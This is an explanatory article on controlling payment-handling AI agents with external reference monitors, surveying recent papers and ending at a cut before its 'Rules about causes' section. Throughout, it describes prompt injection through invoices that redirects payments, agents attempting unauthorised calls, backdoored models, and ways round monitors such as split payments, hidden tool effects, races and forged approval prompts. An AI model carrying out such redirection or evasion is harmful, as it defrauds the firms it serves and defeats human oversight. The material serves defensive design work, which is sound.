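# Effect-based enforcement for AI agents that use financial and account systems

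## What it means to check an agent's effects

Effect-based enforcement is a method of controlling AI agents that can move money or change accounts. An agent here is a language model that chooses and issues tool calls to carry out a task. A tool call is a structured request with a tool name and arguments, such as a transfer with a payee and an amount. A check outside the model determines what a proposed call would change, such as an account balance or a set of bank details, and allows the change only if current rules and approvals cover it. The agent's explanation for the change does not count as approval.

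The idea comes from operating-system security in the early 1970s. It matters for agents now because they read material written by strangers while holding working credentials.

In this example, a firm's agent can spend from a balance of €10,000. It may pay five approved payees, up to €2,000 each per day. Any payment above €1,000 and any change to a payee's bank details need an approval, which is a recorded permission from a user or owner for a stated effect or class of effects. An invoice for €1,200 arrives in the name of one of the five payees. The amount is within the daily limit but above the approval threshold, so the payment should wait for a person to approve it, then go out once, to the account the firm has on file.

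### From tool call to debit

The host program shows the model a list of tools with descriptions, and the model emits a call, such as one to pay a particular payee €1,200. The host matches the tool name to a function and runs it on the arguments. That function uses the firm's credentials to send a request to the provider, the service that makes an effect durable (here, the bank). The result goes back into the model's context and may shape its next call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the moment of the call as the natural place for an authorisation decision, because a broad credential granted at the start doesn't determine whether this particular payment is authorised.

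Commit is the point when the provider makes the effect durable. The firm can drop the request before then, but undoing the effect afterward requires a refund or a recall, and probably somebody else's cooperation.

In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) distinguishes a tool's output from its effect. The output is what the tool returns to the agent, such as a success message, and the effect is the change in the outside system. The agent can't always infer the effect from the output. After a timeout, for example, it doesn't know whether the debit happened. Errico also distinguishes between reversible effects, irreversible effects (such as financial transfers), and effects that trigger others downstream. A change of bank details belongs in the last group because it moves no money itself but redirects every later payment to that payee.

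*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public source code of two frameworks for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. All three limit which tools an agent can call, but by default none requires a check that the firm has authorised the specific values in a call. In a demonstration with a mocked merchant system, LangChain executed a call that changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's account. A gate that compared the account with a list of verified accounts refused the identical call. Type checking did not stop the change because the attacker's account number was well formed. The audit covers only defaults in public code. Developers can add the missing check, and Stripe's own servers may apply others.

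### The confused deputy

An agent might issue such a call by mistake, but the more worrying cause is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads leads it to follow an attacker's instructions. The invoice could contain a line stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the new details must go into the system before payment. The clerk's request and the invoice's text enter the same context, and the model does not reliably distinguish instructions from data.

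How often this works depends heavily on the model. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the injected text presented the dangerous action as a necessary step in the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised call in 60% of trials, and the 15 flagship models did so in 19%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The attempts took place in a sandbox and the averages have no confidence intervals, so the gap between the groups is suggestive at best.

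The underlying problem takes its name from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at a time-sharing company. The compiler had a licence to write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics, and it also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each write.

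A payment agent is in the same position. It holds the firm's credential and takes direction from the clerk and, through injection, from whoever wrote the invoice. The bank sees a valid credential whichever of them directed the agent. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes the agent as a deputy that uses the user's privileges. A small deviation in its instructions can therefore result in a transaction.

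*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack more narrowly, as one where the agent has a permission that the user lacks. For example, an employee might ask an agent with administrator rights for everyone's salaries. This definition misses the clerk's case, because the clerk may well have the right to change a supplier's bank details but never asked for the change. Checking the clerk's general permissions would therefore let the forged change through, so the firm needs a record of what someone permitted for this specific effect.

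### Anderson's three requirements

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on behalf of a panel advising the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and the panel assumed that some of them would be malicious while having every right to log in and run programs. Its proposal was the reference monitor, which validates every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

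- It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter it, its verdicts mean nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs run with the check suspended, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson showed how a real system failed to meet the requirements for a reference monitor. On a Honeywell machine of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system's supervisor ran with that confinement switched off. If the supervisor itself is counted as the monitor, the monitor was 200,000–300,000 instructions long, far too many to verify.

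In the payment setting, the monitor (short for reference monitor) is a component outside the agent that checks every protected effect, that the agent cannot alter, and that is small enough to verify. The first property, called complete mediation, means that no protected effect can occur without passing the monitor. It fails if the agent can read a file that contains a copy of the bank key. The second property, being tamper-proof, means that the agent cannot edit the rules, the approvals or the running total of today's spending. The third property allows code that compares an amount with a limit, because such code is easy to verify. It rules out a second language model, which would be a judge (a fallible decision-maker that rules on questions fixed code cannot settle), because no test of such a model comes close to Anderson's standard.

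Anderson's 1972 design has to be extended to handle payment limits. It represents permissions as a table of users against files, with an entry such as "read" or "write" in each cell. Such a table cannot express a limit of €2,000 per day, because the same call can be allowed at ten o'clock and forbidden at noon if payments in between have used up the limit. The monitor therefore has to keep a record of what has already been spent, which causes much of the difficulty with payments. The design also assumes that users are reliably identified, communications are protected and the hardware works.

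### The model, the plan or the effect

A firm could instead rely on the model to behave well, using training, careful prompts and filters for suspicious text. The advantage is that a good model may notice an odd invoice when no rule covers the oddity, but this approach offers no guarantee. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, grant that such defences make an agent less likely to follow injected instructions, but point out that nothing in the defences' structure prevents it. Errico's reasons are that the same input can produce different outputs and that nobody can inspect the reasoning in between. Good behaviour in testing may therefore not carry over to an input the testers never tried. A zero attempt rate in one benchmark is useful but limited evidence, because an attacker can write text that the benchmark did not include.

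Another candidate is the plan, meaning the steps an agent says or computes that it will take, as distinct from the effects that follow. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions $\pi = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ drawn from the agent's tools, each paired with the state before it runs. The CaMeL defence uses a plan fixed in advance. According to *ConfGuard* (2026), CaMeL extracts the control flow and data flow from the trusted user's request and runs the resulting plan in a restricted interpreter. The interpreter records which sources influenced a value or an action, known as its provenance.

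Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay the invoice. The plan is to read the invoice, look up the payee and pay. An injected instruction to change the bank details would require a step that is not in the plan, so the interpreter could not run it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes this idea by modeling injection as calls or programs absent from the plan. It compares an agent that can only follow the plan with one that can deviate, with both running under a monitor.

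The plan is made before anyone reads the invoice, so its steps stay the same if an attacker writes €1,900 where the supplier would have written €1,200. Provenance tracking doesn't reveal the change either, because it correctly traces the amount to the invoice, as it would for an honest one. The plan also doesn't account for a payment that another process makes a few minutes later.

Fixed plans also reduce benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes with a defence in place. *ConfGuard* reports that CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents and defences against them. Hempel and colleagues found that defences of this type complete almost no open-ended work, where each step depends on the result of the last. Paying a routine invoice is not open-ended, so a payments team might accept the restriction, but a team whose agent resolves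 billing disputes probably could not.

The only thing left to trust is the effect, a change outside the agent that others can observe. Hempel and colleagues count an outgoing event as an effect if releasing it makes it externally observable. It doesn't matter whether a tool call or a script the agent wrote produced the event. The cause of a bad request doesn't matter either. Mellafe Zuvic notes that a model with a hidden backdoor and a model that has read a malicious email can propose the same payout change, and the same rule blocks both. In the firm's case, the monitor holds the €1,200 payment until someone approves it. It also refuses a sixth payee, a €2,500 transfer and an unapproved change of bank details, however convincing the justification.

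Checking an agent's effects misses whatever the rules leave out. A fake invoice for €900 from an approved payee satisfies every rule. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) state in *Agenra* that the monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy. In a review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues report that the guarantees of runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons, so a harmful series of harmless-looking payments is hard to rule out.

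A firm can use all three, and probably should, since a better model and a tighter plan both reduce the number of bad requests that reach the monitor. The argument for basing the final decision on a request's effect is that the monitor can still block a bad request when the model and the plan have both failed.

### What the firm must still trust

The threat model for all this treats the agent as fully untrusted. Hempel and colleagues let it issue any operation on any channel, including attempts to mislead the monitor about an effect's purpose. Their attacker controls the content the agent reads and knows the monitor's design and rules. Even so, a good deal has to work correctly:

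- The monitor, the machine it runs on, the cryptographic keys, and the isolation that closes off other routes to the bank.
- The rules and their origin. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy derive from model output at any stage, even during offline drafting, because an injection that corrupts a call could otherwise corrupt the rule that judges it.
- The records that the rules consult, such as the payee list and the bank details on file. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give the case of a compromised directory that returns a wrong address while the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly.
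- The tool code and the provider. A payment function that ignores its amount argument defeats any check on the amount.
- The people who approve. Errico counts them as only partly trusted, since an attacker can deceive or pressure them.

Hempel and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. Confinement means that effects leave only through the monitor and only once it releases them, which they claim holds even against a fully hostile agent. Authorisation means that the monitor releases the right effects. For this they assume a less hostile agent, one that may obey injected instructions but does not deliberately disguise where a value came from. A monitor at the boundary cannot trace a value through an agent that encodes it. The firm's rules are fairly robust to this, because the payee, the amount and the daily total do not depend on whether the agent is honest about sources. A rule such as "pay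 only amounts that appear on a genuine invoice" would be much more vulnerable.

The threat model also leaves out harm that the agent causes through its reply alone. For example, if the monitor refuses a payment, the agent could still ask the clerk in its reply to transfer the money by hand.

### Gaps, races and hostile inputs

An authorisation gap is a difference between what valid authority covers and the effect that occurs, caused by a missing rule, too wide a scope or a stale approval. The firm already has such a gap, because its agent can pay the €1,200 invoice as two payments of €600, neither of which needs approval. The agent can also empty the €10,000 balance in one day, within every limit and without human approval, by making two payments of €1,000 to each of the five payees.

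Races can occur even when the rules are right. In a time-of-check to time-of-use race, a fact changes after the monitor checks it but before the monitor relies on it. Suppose the €1,200 payment has its approval, and a €900 payment to the same payee arrives at the same moment. Both checks pass because nothing has been spent yet today, and €2,100 goes out against a limit of €2,000. The usual remedy is a reservation, which records a claim on part of a budget or approval before the effect so that no other request can use it. Retries cause a related problem. If the bank's answer gets lost and the agent sends the request again, the supplier may receive €1,200 twice. An idempotency key guards against this by letting the provider recognise a repeated request and return the first result instead of acting again. Formal proofs do not necessarily cover these cases, and those of Ammanaghatta Shivakumar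 and colleagues assume one call at a time.

Adversarial inputs are the remaining source of failure. An attacker can write an invoice to pass the check, with the right supplier name, an amount just under the threshold, and a plausible reason for urgency. If a judge rules on doubtful cases, the attacker can address text to the judge too, because it has to read the same untrusted material as the agent. Attackers can also target human approvers. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts, so that the action shown on screen differed from the one that ran.

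## Making every effect pass through the check

Complete mediation depends on where the firm puts the monitor. It can go in the part of the agent framework that matches a tool call to a function, in a gateway with sole access to the bank credentials, at the boundary between programs and the operating system, or at the provider (here, the bank). A monitor inside the framework receives a clear description of each call but is easy to bypass. No payment can bypass a monitor at the bank, because every payment commits there, but the bank has little information about what the clerk asked for.

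### Inside the agent framework

A monitor in the framework receives the tool name and arguments just before the function runs, so a rule can compare the payee and amount with the firm's limits. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an interceptor of this kind for 14 agent frameworks. It patches the libraries that connect an agent to its model, without changing the agent's own code. When the model emits a tool call, the interceptor suspends execution and sends the call to a separate server. The server extracts the text strings from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares them with 22 patterns typical of known attacks. It then checks the call against the firm's policies and allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review.

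Yuan and colleagues tested the interceptor on 48 attacks compiled from published techniques and earlier benchmarks, and it blocked all of them. Eleven were SQL injections (hostile database commands hidden in input) and 11 were prompt injections. The rest covered shell commands, file access, data theft and payloads in deeply nested arguments. The interceptor also flagged 6 of 500 benign calls (1.2%), all of them database queries with an "or" condition that resembles a common injection. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local deployment, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was 23.1 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model takes to respond.

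The interceptor's perfect score on 48 attacks shows that it handles the attacks its designers had in mind. Even if those attacks were a random sample of real ones, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6% (the upper 95% confidence bound). They are not a random sample, because the same team chose the attacks and wrote the patterns, and no attacker had a chance to study the patterns and adapt. The false-positive rate has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 2.6%, but it would change with the share of database queries in the firm's traffic. The bigger gap for payments is that none of the attack categories covers a well-formed transfer to the wrong account, which the firm would have to catch with its own policy.

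The interceptor's threat model excludes calls that never reach it, so a script that finds the bank key can contact the bank unchecked. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) partly addresses this with a program that scans code for direct calls to protected functions. The scan misses calls that the code assembles at run time and calls inside third-party libraries, so it mainly catches direct calls made by mistake.

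### A gateway that holds the credentials

The firm can close that route by moving the bank key out of the agent's reach and into a gateway. The agent can still write a script, but the bank will reject a request without the key. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) uses this design, in which only a trusted executor can call services to perform external actions. Ma and Schmid argue that checking arguments is not enough while the agent can reach a service some other way. A tool that takes no arguments, such as "release all due payments", also gives an argument filter nothing to inspect, but the executor can still refuse to send the request.

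A gateway can also use context that the bank lacks. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes one for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The gateway sends a policy engine the identities of the agent and user, the tool and its arguments, and session details. The design also restricts which network addresses the agent can contact, so a leaked key would not by itself let the agent reach the bank.

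The delay is again small. Ma and Schmid measured about 15 milliseconds for a policy check, or 149 milliseconds in a variant that splits the decision between two evaluators. Most of the effort goes into finding every route to an effect and keeping the list current. In *Causality Laundering* (2026), for example, the monitor is the only proxy between the model and the tool server. The claim of complete mediation holds only for that deployment and would fail if there were a second connection to the server.

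*Governed MCP* (2026) shows that a claim of complete mediation can easily be wrong. The paper's first version claimed that a monitor built into an operating system's kernel completely mediated 123 paths. A later count on the running system found 59 paths from agent to system, of which the monitor covered 43. The revised paper withdraws the original claim and claims complete mediation for only two groups of paths.

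### The operating-system boundary

A monitor at the operating-system boundary observes files, processes and network connections from any program, including scripts the agent writes. Hempel and colleagues point out that a monitor in the framework, by contrast, receives only the actions an agent declares. However, it is difficult to work out what the low-level events at the operating-system boundary mean.

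*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and traces its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests. Tether infers simpler actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload" from the trace and checks them against its rules. If the rules allow every action, Tether commits the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

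This kind of tracing matters most when the agent has a general shell (a command line) instead of typed tools, which have named arguments. Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with Dogwood, Amazon's rule language for sequences of tool calls. In their example, an agent may upload a status report but must not upload an inventory file. The agent copies the inventory over the report and then uploads the report. With a typed copy tool, the call's arguments include the source and destination, so a Dogwood rule can detect the copy and block the upload. With a shell, each call is only a string of text, and the rule has to specify the exact copy command, so the agent can evade it with a different command that does the same thing.

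Even with typed tools, the agent could copy the inventory to a temporary file first, and the firm would need another rule for two-step copies. With $m$ copy-like tools and chains of up to $k$ steps, the firm needs $\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$ patterns, or 14 for two tools and three steps. Tether instead attaches a sensitivity label to each file and passes it on with every copy, so one rule covers a chain of any length.

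Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two coding benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 benign runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model as the judge, blocked 91.6% of the same attacks in its default configuration and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the benign runs. The comparison favours Tether because "in scope" means Tether can trace every action in the run, which rules out runs with background processes or database queries. The team also refined its policy against benchmark traces, so Tether could perform worse on unfamiliar tasks. In a separate test on ten tasks, a red-team agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the team fixed gaps in the tracing.

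Encryption is a further obstacle for the firm, because Tether decrypts web traffic only for the simulated services in its tests. On a real connection, it could identify the bank's address but not the payee or the amount, unless the firm added a proxy to decrypt the traffic. Tracing is also slow enough that it delayed the experiments. *AgentBouncer* (2026) likewise intercepts system calls before the kernel executes them, but it uses a language model to decide whether they are safe.

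The operating-system boundary is probably more useful for forcing traffic through a gateway than for judging individual payments. *Stop Means Stop* includes such a setup, in which network rules let tool processes contact only the monitor's machine. This takes more work to integrate than a check in the framework, but it does not rely on developers remembering to call the monitor.

### The provider

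The bank can check a payment against the current balance and its own queue of pending payments, while a gateway may have this information only from an earlier query. However, the bank controls only its own effects, so it cannot stop the agent from emailing a supplier or changing a record in the firm's accounts. The firm also depends on whatever controls the bank offers.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents could keep more of their usefulness if web services helped enforce the user's policy. The paper's prototype restricts network access by domain, so it cannot distinguish reading a social media post from publishing one. A bank that serves balance queries and transfers from the same domain would pose the same problem. The bank can easily distinguish the two requests, but it needs the firm's rules to decide which to allow.

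### When a call does more than it declares

A monitor can receive every call and still miss an effect, if a call does more than its name and arguments suggest. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, state the condition that rules this out:

$$\mathrm{Eff}(S,a) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a)$$

Here $a$ is an action and $S$ is the state in which it runs, including the agent's memory, its tools and the stage of its task. $\mathrm{Req}(a)$ is the set of protected effects that the monitor has verified as the request, and $\mathrm{Eff}(S,a)$ is the set that the action produces. Every protected effect the action produces must already be part of the request the monitor judged.

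The user fixes a ceiling $B$, the set of effects that the agent may ever produce under this grant. At time $t$, a subset $P_t \subseteq B$ is active, and the monitor admits an action $a$ only if $\mathrm{Req}(a) \subseteq P_t$. If the condition $\mathrm{Eff}(S,a) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a)$ holds, then $\mathrm{Eff}(S,a) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B$, so no admitted action can exceed the ceiling. The proof also requires complete mediation and a monitor that the agent cannot control. Zhang and Zhang assume the condition but leave its enforcement to whoever builds the system, and they report no measurements.

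Suppose the clerk approves new bank details for a supplier, and the agent calls a tool named "update payee". A €1,200 payment to that supplier is waiting in a queue for its own approval. The tool changes the details and then, as a convenience, releases any payment queued for the same payee:

- $\mathrm{Req}(a)$ = {change the bank details}
- $\mathrm{Eff}(S,a)$ = {change the bank details, pay €1,200}

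The payment is not in $\mathrm{Req}(a)$, so the condition fails and the proof no longer applies. The firm has paid €1,200 without approval, to an account that the same call has just changed. With an empty queue, the same call would have satisfied the condition, so a developer who tested only that case would not have noticed anything wrong.

Whether a monitor can catch the payment depends on its position. If the tool runs on the firm's machine and sends the bank two separate requests, the four positions compare as follows:

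| Position | What the monitor receives | Can it stop the €1,200? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | One call to "update payee" | No, unless it knows about the hidden payment |
| Gateway | A request to change details and a request to pay | Yes |
| Operating-system boundary | Encrypted traffic to the bank | Only by decrypting it or cutting off the bank |
| Provider | Both requests | Yes, if the bank checks for an approval |

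If the bank itself releases the queue when the details change, the gateway receives only one request and misses the payment too. The cleanest fix is to separate the two functions, so that releasing a payment needs its own call and approval. Where that isn't possible, the firm can add the potential payment to $\mathrm{Req}(a)$. The monitor will then require approval for a payment even when the queue is empty, which is safe but inconvenient.

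Both repairs require the firm to know about the hidden payment. Adam and colleagues look for undisclosed effects by analysing a tool's code before anyone uses it. Their analysis traces data from the tool's inputs to the library functions that access files or the network, then summarises the tool's effects in a synopsis. In one example, a file-writing tool's documentation covers only the file write, but its code also sends the content's length to a metrics service. The synopsis lists both a file write and a network write, so a policy that forbids network access for sensitive code will block the call.

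The analysis considers all possible inputs, so it cannot determine whether a particular write will land in a permitted folder. Developers therefore wrap each effect in a small sandbox that checks the actual path at run time, and a second pass of the analysis verifies that they did this correctly. Adam and colleagues tested the combination in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful variant. It allowed every harmless variant and blocked every harmful one, while the analysis alone also blocked a harmless one. Three scenarios can show that the approach is feasible, but not that it is reliable. The prototype also handles only tools written in Rust.

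For the "update payee" tool, the synopsis would not help much in its current form, because changing the details and releasing the payment would both appear as network writes. To tell the two apart, the analysis would need labels on the bank's library functions. It also cannot follow code into an outside service, so it would miss a payment release that happens inside the bank.

The tool's behaviour may also change later. Zhang and Zhang note that an unchanged wrapper can call a different remote implementation, and its name and description won't reveal the change. For a remote tool server, Adam and colleagues call for remote attestation, which uses trusted hardware to prove that the server is running the code they analysed.

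### What the agent reads

Controlling an agent's outward effects does not limit what it learns. Ma and Schmid explain that an external effect occurs when a service executes a request, but disclosure occurs as soon as sensitive data reaches the agent. If the agent opens the firm's payroll file while looking for a supplier, blocking its next payment does not undo the disclosure. The agent can still repeat the data in its reply, store it in memory or pass it to another agent.

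Ma and Schmid's results for Faramesh, a system that checks actions before they execute, show that blocking harmful actions does not necessarily prevent data leaks. Faramesh stopped all 2,000 attacks in a benchmark of harmful actions. In a benchmark of data leaks, however, 94% of 496 attacked scenarios leaked data, the same share as with no defence. Ma and Schmid supplied the policies for these tests, which may have affected the results, but a check on actions has no obvious way to remove data that the agent already holds.

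Their own system adds a second gateway for data the agent reads. It stores each sensitive value and gives the agent a reference ID with a short summary, such as the vendor, amount and due date of an invoice. The agent can include the ID in a request, and the executor substitutes the real value only after checking that the request was approved. With both gateways, data leaked in 16 of the 496 scenarios, in 15 of them through the agent's final answer.

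A smaller test tried each control without the other. With the check on actions but no reference IDs, data leaked through messages between agents in 5 of 24 attacked scenarios and through shared memory in 2. With reference IDs but no check on actions, neither channel leaked. The numbers are small, but they fit the explanation.

The gateway protects only the fields it lists as sensitive, and the agent still learns whatever the summary contains. This approach works well for bank account numbers, which the agent needs to use but has no reason to read. An invoice is harder to protect because the agent has to understand it to do its job.

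Another option is to apply the monitor's rules to reads as well. Tether's policy refuses reads of files labelled secret, but system calls don't show whether the agent used what a command read. When an agent searched the whole file system for a piece of text, Tether counted the secret files as read and blocked the agent's further actions. Reads of secret or sensitive files accounted for 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms.

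## Writing rules over payments and account state

Once every payment passes through the monitor, the firm has to write rules that the monitor can apply. A clerk can follow a sentence such as "no more than €2,000 per payee per day" and fill in the rest from common sense. A program needs to know which facts the sentence depends on and where to find them. A rule over payments can read four kinds of facts:

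- The arguments of the call, such as the payee, the amount and the account number. The €1,000 approval threshold depends mainly on the amount.
- The state of the account, such as the balance or the bank details on file.
- Past effects, such as what the firm has already paid today.
- Provenance, such as whether an account number came from the payee list or from an invoice.

The rule returns a verdict to allow, refuse or hold a call. A payments monitor needs the hold verdict so that the €1,200 invoice can wait for its approval. The firm also has to choose a default verdict for calls that no rule covers and a way to settle conflicts between rules. A refusal usually overrides a permission.

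### The daily cap as a counter

For the daily cap, the monitor keeps one counter for each payee and day, starting at zero. When the agent proposes a payment of amount $a$ to payee $p$ on day $d$, the monitor tests

$$\mathrm{spent}(p,d) + a \le 2000$$

If the payment passes this test and every other rule, the monitor adds $a$ to the counter and sends the payment. Otherwise the counter stays as it was. Suppose the €1,200 invoice has its approval, and three more requests for the same payee follow on the same day:

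| Request | Spent before | Test | Verdict | Spent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,200 | €0 | 1,200 ≤ 2,000 | Allow | €1,200 |
| €900 | €1,200 | 2,100 ≤ 2,000 | Refuse | €1,200 |
| €800 | €1,200 | 2,000 ≤ 2,000 | Allow | €2,000 |
| €1 | €2,000 | 2,001 ≤ 2,000 | Refuse | €2,000 |

The arithmetic is simple, but the definitions are easy to get wrong. If the counter uses the payee's name as typed, "Acme Ltd" and "ACME Limited" each get a separate €2,000 cap. A negative amount would lower the counter, so the monitor has to reject it. A cap per calendar day lets the agent pay €2,000 just before midnight and €2,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour window prevents that, but the monitor must then store the time of each payment. The test also assumes that the monitor handles one request at a time.

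The firm must also decide what happens to the counter when a payment fails. Agenra, the policy language of Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, deducts from a permission before the tool runs and never restores the amount, because a failed call may still have had its effect. Under that rule, a €1,200 payment that times out leaves only €800 for the rest of the day, even if the bank never received the request. This is safe but occasionally inconvenient, and a person can correct the counter after checking with the bank.

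The monitor must take the value of $\mathrm{spent}(p,d)$ from trusted records rather than from the agent. An invoice could falsely state that the morning's €1,200 payment had bounced. If the agent believed this and reported a total of zero, a monitor that relied on its report would allow a further €900, and the payee would receive €2,100. The agent could make the same mistake without an attacker, for example after a timeout.

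Two better sources are the monitor's log of the payments it released and the bank's statement. The log omits a payment that the clerk made by hand in online banking, and the statement may not yet show recent payments. The safest way to compute the total is to merge the two and match entries by transaction number, so that no payment counts twice.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) builds this restriction into its monitor, which collects facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's claims. This restriction is not enough by itself, because an invoice also reaches the agent as a tool result. Agenra is stricter about values such as addresses. It requires the application to name in advance the lookup, its arguments and the authoritative field. The firm's agent could then take a supplier's account number only from one field of the payee directory. If a second lookup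 in the same task returned a different number, the monitor would discard the entry for the rest of the task, and the agent could not pay that supplier until a new task began.

### Well-formed transactions and separation of duties

Businesses had rules like these long before they used AI agents. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), Clark and Wilson argued that military security concentrated on preventing disclosure, while businesses worried more about fraud and error. They based their model of data integrity on two commercial practices.

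A well-formed transaction lets users change important data only through procedures that keep it consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, each entry has a matching one, so an imbalance reveals a mistake. The firm's agent therefore has a tool for paying, which records the payment and updates the daily counter in the same procedure, but no tool for setting a balance or editing the counter directly. Procedures that take data from outside, such as the amount on an invoice, must either convert it into valid data or reject it.

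The other practice is separation of duties. One person orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises payment, so paying a fake supplier would require collusion. Clark and Wilson's permissions connect a user, a procedure and the data that the procedure may change, whereas Anderson's table lists users against files. Under their rules, a person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

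An agent that can both add a payee and pay it holds two duties that a careful business would separate. Splitting them between two agents probably helps less than it appears to, because if both run on the same model and read the same invoice, one injected instruction may work on both. A person is a more independent second party. The monitor can enforce the separation by requiring the approver and the requester to differ, provided it can identify both.

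Clark and Wilson also divided their nine rules into four that the computer system enforces and five that people must certify. The system can enforce who runs which procedure, but people have to judge whether the procedure does what the business intends. Newer systems automate much more of the enforcement, and parts of it have been proved correct, but people still have to make that judgement.

### Triggers and responses

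A simple way to write a rule is to attach a response to an event. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a list of predicates (conditions that are true or false) and one or more responses. In its banking example, the trigger is a transfer, the predicate is true if the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response asks the user to confirm. The firm's approval threshold would have the same form, with a predicate that is true for amounts above €1,000.

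AgentSpec runs inside the agent framework and intercepts the agent before an action, after the action's result and at the end of the task. When an event matches a rule's trigger, AgentSpec evaluates that rule's predicates, which are ordinary Python functions that read the user's instruction and the history of the run. If all of them are true, it applies the rule's response, which can stop the agent, ask the user, run a preset action or have the model re-examine its own decision. The firm should avoid the last option because it has the model judge its own payment. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead.

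AgentSpec keeps only the history of the current run. A predicate could add up the payments in that history, but the total would start from zero on the agent's next run. To enforce the daily cap, the predicate would have to query the firm's payment log.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on code execution, household robots and driving, but not on payments, and gave no formal proofs about the language. On SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of household hazards, the robot agent without AgentSpec carried out 79% of the instructions in the worst of ten hazard categories. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any category. The team wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks, so the result shows that the language can express such rules, but is weaker evidence about hazards that the rule's author did not anticipate. Evaluating the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds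 on average.

### Rules about order

Other rules require one step before another, such as identifying a customer before refunding an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which is designed to enforce such rules. Agent-C keeps a trace of each call, including its arguments, its output and the relevant account state just before the call. One rule lets the agent read an order only after it has successfully looked up the user by email, and only if that user owns the order.

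To check a proposed call $c$, Agent-C adds it to the trace $\tau$ and translates both the trace and the specification $\Psi$ into logic. It then uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to test whether

$$[\![\tau :: c]\!] \wedge [\![\Psi]\!]$$

is satisfiable. Suppose the agent tries to read an order without a lookup. The specification requires an earlier lookup, but the trace already fixes every earlier event and none of them is a lookup. No continuation of the run can repair this, so Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another. A rule about the future, such as "close every file you open", can remain unmet for a while because a later call may still satisfy it. Agent-C checks it again when the agent tries to finish.

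Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complies with the specification so far, it still complies after any call that Agent-C returns. The proof is short because the algorithm cannot return a tool call without a positive result from the solver. The one exception is an internal error message that has no effect on any account. The proof assumes that no other process changes the account state. Agent-C's language could express the daily cap as a state check, since it supports addition and comparison, but a second agent paying from the same account would violate that assumption.

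The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. With the policy only in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 93% of retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks, and GPT-5's rates were almost the same. With Agent-C, both models complied in every task. This follows from the theorem, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation works.

The team also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which a simulated customer pursues something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful goal in 29% of the retail tasks without Agent-C and in none with it. With only 17 tasks, the true rate for such attacks under Agent-C could still be as high as about 16% (the upper 95% confidence bound).

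Kamath and colleagues wrote the same policies in AgentSpec to compare it with Agent-C. With AgentSpec and the open model Qwen3-32B, the agent complied in 84% of retail tasks and 79% of airline tasks. They say that AgentSpec cannot express conditions on tool state. A Python predicate could in principle query that state, so part of the gap between the two systems may come from how they wrote the rules. Agent-C also raised this model's average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

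### Rules about causes

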